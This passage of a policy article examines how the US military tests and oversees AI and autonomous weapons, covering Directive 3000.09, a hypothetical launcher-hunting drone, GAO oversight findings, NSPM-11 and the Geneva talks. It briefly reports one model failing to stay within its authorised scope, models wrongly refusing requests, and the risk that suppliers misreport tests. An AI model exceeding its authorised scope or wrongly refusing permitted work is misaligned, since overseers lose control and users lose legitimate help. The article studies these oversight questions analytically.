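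Suppliers also run tests, and buyers mostly have to trust them to report the results honestly. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In September it shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. The tests revealed the problem, but OpenAI had designed them and decided which results were bad enough to stop a release. The Pentagon could require suppliers to hand over their full results, including those for versions they decided not to sell.

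Both kinds of test keep their value when the model version is fixed, and Anthropic cannot replace a delivered Claude model without the department's agreement. Michael warned in his memo that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, but this can happen only when a new model replaces the old one. The conditions in which a fixed model is used still change, so the department has to watch for distribution shift. It also has to decide how long to keep a well-tested model when a better one is available, and a rule that favours adoption within 30 days encourages it to choose the newer, less tested model.

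Using several suppliers protects a military if one of them withdraws or goes bankrupt. It may also help when one model wrongly refuses a request, though a second model may well refuse it too, because companies train their models on similar text and many train them to refuse similar things. A second supplier is useful only if staff can switch to it quickly. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that its staff could not switch quickly.

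The department would be more independent if it had a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. It could keep using the model after a quarrel with its developer, or retrain it to remove unwanted refusals. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* points out that the department needs AI systems that it can modify and upgrade. But whoever retrains a model becomes one of its programmers and has to find out what else the retraining changed. A model retrained to stop refusing legitimate orders may also become less likely to object to a mistaken one.

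Training records would show what the supplier rewarded and which refusals it intended. They would have helped in the dispute over Claude Gov, where the courts had to infer from emails and two incidents what Anthropic might do. But the supplier writes the records, so they protect better against mistakes and misunderstandings than against deliberate deception.

Engineers can also limit the harm from a refusal. If the battery's model refuses a request or takes longer than half a second, the software can return to the ordinary radar display, and the crew can practise working without the model. This fallback works whether the cause is the supplier's training or a broken cable. It does not protect against a model that promptly picks the wrong target, which is the failure Anthropic warned about.

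## The American directive on autonomous weapons and the rules on testing

American policy for weapons already includes many of the precautions that a buyer could take with a language model. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires the Department of Defense to test an autonomous weapon against a realistic enemy, test it again after changes, and watch for shifts in the conditions of use. Most of these requirements do not cover software that helps people choose targets, such as Maven.

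People have often misread the directive. An official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that campaigners outside the Pentagon thought it was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside thought autonomous weapons were forbidden. Lawfare explains that the directive determines which weapons need an extra review before the Pentagon can develop them, and neither bans nor permits any particular type.

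The directive's best-known phrase requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the glossary does not define. The phrase cannot mean a human in the loop, because the directive sets out how to approve autonomous weapons. Even a human on the loop is optional, though a weapon that has one may avoid the extra review. The wording is vague because a level of judgement that suits a gun shooting at incoming missiles may be far too low for an attack on a building. But this vagueness also makes the standard depend heavily on who applies it.

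### An imagined drone and its reviewers

Suppose the Army wants a drone to hunt mobile missile launchers. It flies to a square 20 kilometres on each side, searches for up to two hours, and attacks any vehicle that its neural network classifies as a launcher. The drone works without a link to an operator because the enemy jams radio signals.

The Army must first determine whether the drone needs a senior review. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and needs none. The operator may select a specific group, such as three launchers in a satellite photograph. But an order to attack every launcher of a certain model does not count as selecting a specific group, because the directive treats a model as a type of target. The drone is therefore an autonomous weapon system, even though an officer chose what it should look for.

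Autonomous weapons exempt from the senior review include supervised ones that target attacking equipment to defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones. The hypothetical missile battery would qualify, because its operator can stop it and there are people on the base. Patriot's automatic mode presumably would too, despite the shootdowns of 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests, which matters more than the review if the testing is good. The drone needs approval twice because it searches for targets unsupervised.

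The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the design before development begins. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise judgement when they plan and use the weapon. The Army could argue that the commander does this when he chooses the square, the hours and the type of target. This is a real judgement if he knows who else is in the square, but it goes out of date. During a two-hour search, a bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could start 120 kilometres away and still enter the square. If the search lasted 15 minutes, he would only have to think about traffic within 15 kilometres.

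The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or ask an operator. The drone has no link to an operator, so it must stop, and a run-time monitor could enforce this reliably. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area. A week-long search of a whole province would comply if the commander intended it and the reviewers agreed.

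The directive requires the drone to go through verification, validation and operational testing, and to work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The testers therefore need a team that plays the enemy, sees what the drone attacked, then covers the launchers with nets and disguises lorries as launchers. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of ordinary trials, in which testers can simply park some launchers in a field.

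The directive sets neither a number of trials nor a maximum error rate. Under it, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", and the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum standards of reliability. Suppose the drone passes 200 civilian lorries on each flight and mistakes one in 10,000 for a launcher. It would wrongly attack a lorry about once in 50 flights, or about ten times if the Army sent out 500 drones. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 30,000 lorries without a mistake to show that the rate is no worse than this. They could get that many quite cheaply from recordings, but only of roads that somebody had recorded. If the enemy began to disguise launchers as lorries, programmers might lower the drone's threshold to catch them, which would put real lorries in more danger than the tests had shown.

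Before the drone can be used, three officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The Army must now show that it has carried out what it had only planned, including adequate training for operators and a legal review. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform itself. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would have struggled to meet this requirement, because an order to ready the launchers also caused one of them to fire.

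Once the drone is in service, testers have to check that each change has not weakened its critical safety features. A new version needs two new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. If programmers retrain the drone every week for a year, each of the 52 versions may be very like the one before, yet the last may be quite unlike the first. The directive therefore sensibly requires a new version to be compared with the approved weapon, not with its immediate predecessor. But the service that wants to keep using the drone is the first to judge whether the difference has become substantial, and a departmental working group advises only if asked.

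When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews, but not the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review. The Army therefore could not use the waiver to send out an untested drone.

There is little public evidence that officials have ever held one of these reviews, so it is hard to tell how well they work. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The publication concluded that either nobody had proposed a weapon like the drone or any such weapon had received a waiver.

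### The software that advises people

The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. It covers functions inside a weapon that find or rank targets, such as the program that ranks threats for a Patriot battery. It apparently would not apply to a similar program that ranks buildings for a headquarters, as long as other weapons do the shooting. The imagined drone needs approval from four of the department's most senior officials before it can attack one launcher, while software that proposes 1,000 targets in a day needs no such approval, although it may influence far more deaths. The school in Minab was on a list that people had prepared with such software.

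Military officials and outside analysts agree that the definitions need work but disagree on how much. Emil Michael wants the directive updated, partly because of Golden Dome. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions over starting again. The most far-reaching proposal is in *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank. They want the directive to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that directs the munitions of others.

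This would close a gap, because a program that commands 1,000 simple drones makes the decisions that matter even if none of the drones is autonomous. But it would not cover Maven as Central Command used it in February, or Lavender as the IDF describes it, because a person formally approved each target. A rule that depends on whether somebody approved a target does not address approvals given in 20 seconds. The department would need to require realistic testing, and retesting after changes, for software that recommends targets as well as software that attacks them.

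Other American rules do cover such software, but they are moving in different directions. The department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a new chapter predicts a move from a human in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the chapter, because the official's statement describes present practice and the chapter is about the future.

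The department has been stricter about code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that instructions that took effect in September require programmers to treat anything an AI writes as unverified. AI-written code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as other code, and a person must approve changes that affect safety. Teams must also record which models they used. The rules are good, but they do not provide the extra reviewers that large volumes of AI-written code will require.

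### The people who check

The directive assigns much of its enforcement to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the armed services' trials of their own weapons. The office sets standards for realistic trials, approves the test plans of major programmes, and judges whether a weapon has met the standard. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The cut left fewer people who can tell a service that its trial was too easy and who do not answer to the officers who want the weapon. It did not halve the amount of testing, because the services run most of the trials themselves.

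The department has a separate set of principles, called Responsible AI, for all its AI, including decision-support systems. In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how far the department had put them into practice. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. Of the 64 tasks the department listed in 2022, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. Officials knew of 378 uses of AI across the department and thought the true number was probably higher.

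GAO also questioned ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. They included programs that identify targets and process surveillance. The answers were mixed:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | 4 said no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the output in use? | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 said yes, 4 said no |

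The figures are less damning than some headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) notes that the survey ran from June to August 2025, and that GAO warned against generalising from ten cases. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and all ten offices had taken at least one step to set up oversight. The six that had identified risks may have better oversight than the four that had not, because a team that looks for risks in a targeting program and finds none has probably not looked thoroughly. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because a headquarters would need monitoring to discover a distribution shift, and monitoring is difficult to add if nobody planned to collect the data.

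The principles are also weaker than the directive. In KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO review, described their source as only a memo. A council meant to help offices apply the principles did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Military Times, officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during that period that more cooperation could have eased. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but its AI officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

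### The argument for speed

In a speech in January 2026, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. He said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not do exactly what people intend. The AI strategy he issued that month set a 30-day target for adopting new models and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by law, including some on testing. It also redefined Responsible AI to favour models without a supplier's limits on lawful military use, the issue over which the department and Anthropic fell out.

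President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, applied a similar approach to all national security agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum still holds commanders and agency heads accountable for its protections of privacy and civil liberties. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, lists among the memorandum's aims rigorous testing throughout a system's life and a guarantee that no supplier can alter or disable a system without federal approval. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights as lip service.

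Bondar and Mande give the military case for speed in more detail. A single small attack drone in Ukraine can need a team of three to six people, and most drones become useless if jamming cuts the link to the operator. The imagined drone avoids both problems. They report that Russia has come closest to full autonomy and learns from every engagement, and they argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They are right, and a reviewer who delays a good weapon should consider the soldiers who die without it.

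But the argument supports faster approvals much better than it supports less testing. If a weapon takes two months to test and then waits ten months for signatures, the department could save most of the year without dropping any trials. Hegseth's complaint about committees is strongest in such cases. His comparison between slowness and imperfect alignment also requires some estimate of how often a system goes wrong, which testers produce. Bondar and Mande themselves want the military to experiment in its own exercises and systematically assess where autonomous systems fail, which would take more testers.

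Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that people learn a system's limits through testing and training, and that they cannot exercise appropriate judgement over it without knowing those limits. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September that the agencies appeared to have put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

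### Proposals for new rules

NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the department met it. A yearly review suits a technology that changes quickly. It also gives each defence secretary a regular chance to loosen the rules, because the directive is department policy and not a law.

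Coons and Reed would write much of it into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), copies many of the directive's requirements but differs on several important points:

| | Directive of 2023 | Coons and Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an autonomous weapon | Three senior officials at each of two reviews | The under secretary for research and engineering, who consults the vice chairman before use |
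| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years |
| Does a person have to monitor the weapon in use? | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Software that is not a weapon | Excluded | Covers "artificial intelligence capabilities", but with an unclear exception |
| Who can change the rules | The department | Congress |

The imagined drone would have difficulty meeting the third point, since nobody can monitor it without a radio link. The bill makes an exception for a weapon that the defence secretary finds safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the defence committees in Congress, any of which could object within 30 days. This is a sensible way to handle the claim that a machine does better alone, because the Army would have to produce evidence for it.

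The bill would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and using lethal autonomous weapons without "appropriate human judgement". The second ban would not add much, because the bill leaves that phrase nearly as open to interpretation as the directive does. The bill sorts weapons into only two levels, based on whether a failure would pose a low risk to human life or a moderate to high risk.

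Parts of the bill might weaken the present rules if enacted as written. The directive exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden attacks, such as Patriot, only from the senior review, but the bill would exempt them from both its reviews and its testing duties. The bill is meant to cover AI that is not a weapon, but its exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", a phrase taken from the directive. A lawyer for the department could argue that this exempts software like Maven. The bill would also replace three reviewers with one, the under secretary for research and engineering, a post Michael holds. The office in charge of speeding up the department's use of AI has reported to that post since August 2025, so the same official would be responsible both for adopting AI quickly and for deciding whether it was ready.

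Congress often passes measures like this as part of the annual defence authorisation act, so the act for 2027 is the most likely route. If Congress passes neither the bill nor its contents before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

The department is building an organisation to use the weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the department plans to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command working by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command requires a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

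The planners want the command to have powers like those of an armed service, including over what it buys. A command that both buys and uses drones could correct faults faster than the Army did with Patriot, because complaints from the field would reach the people who pay the programmers. But it would also have more reason to accept its own trials as good enough. The milestones Vincent lists cover careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of commander, but not testing. The independent test office would be the natural check on such a command, but it now has about half its former staff.

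### Britain and the Geneva talks

Britain also faces the question of how far a commander can choose targets in advance. Its 2022 policy on defence AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can consist of setting the system's operating limits beforehand, so a British commander who drew the drone's square and chose its hours might already have met the requirement. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. Without one, both those who want to relax human selection of targets and those who want to keep it can claim that existing policy supports them.

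Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than ten years, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

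A review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately.

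In 2019 the members adopted guiding principles that make risk assessment part of designing, developing, testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The principles are not binding, and they set no standard for how much testing is enough. The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that directly target people.

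Negotiators would have to settle what a weapon's users need to predict. The Army might predict fairly accurately that its drones will wrongly attack one lorry in every 50 flights, without knowing which lorry or why. The drone might pass a test of predictability that required only a known error rate, but it would probably fail one that required the commander to foresee what it will attack on a particular afternoon. So would most weapons that rely on a neural network to search a large area for hours. Limiting the drone to a small area and a short search would help it meet the stricter test, because the commander could find out what was there before he launched it. The experts could therefore make progress by agreeing on maximum areas and times for different kinds of target, which the American directive leaves to the commander and his reviewers.
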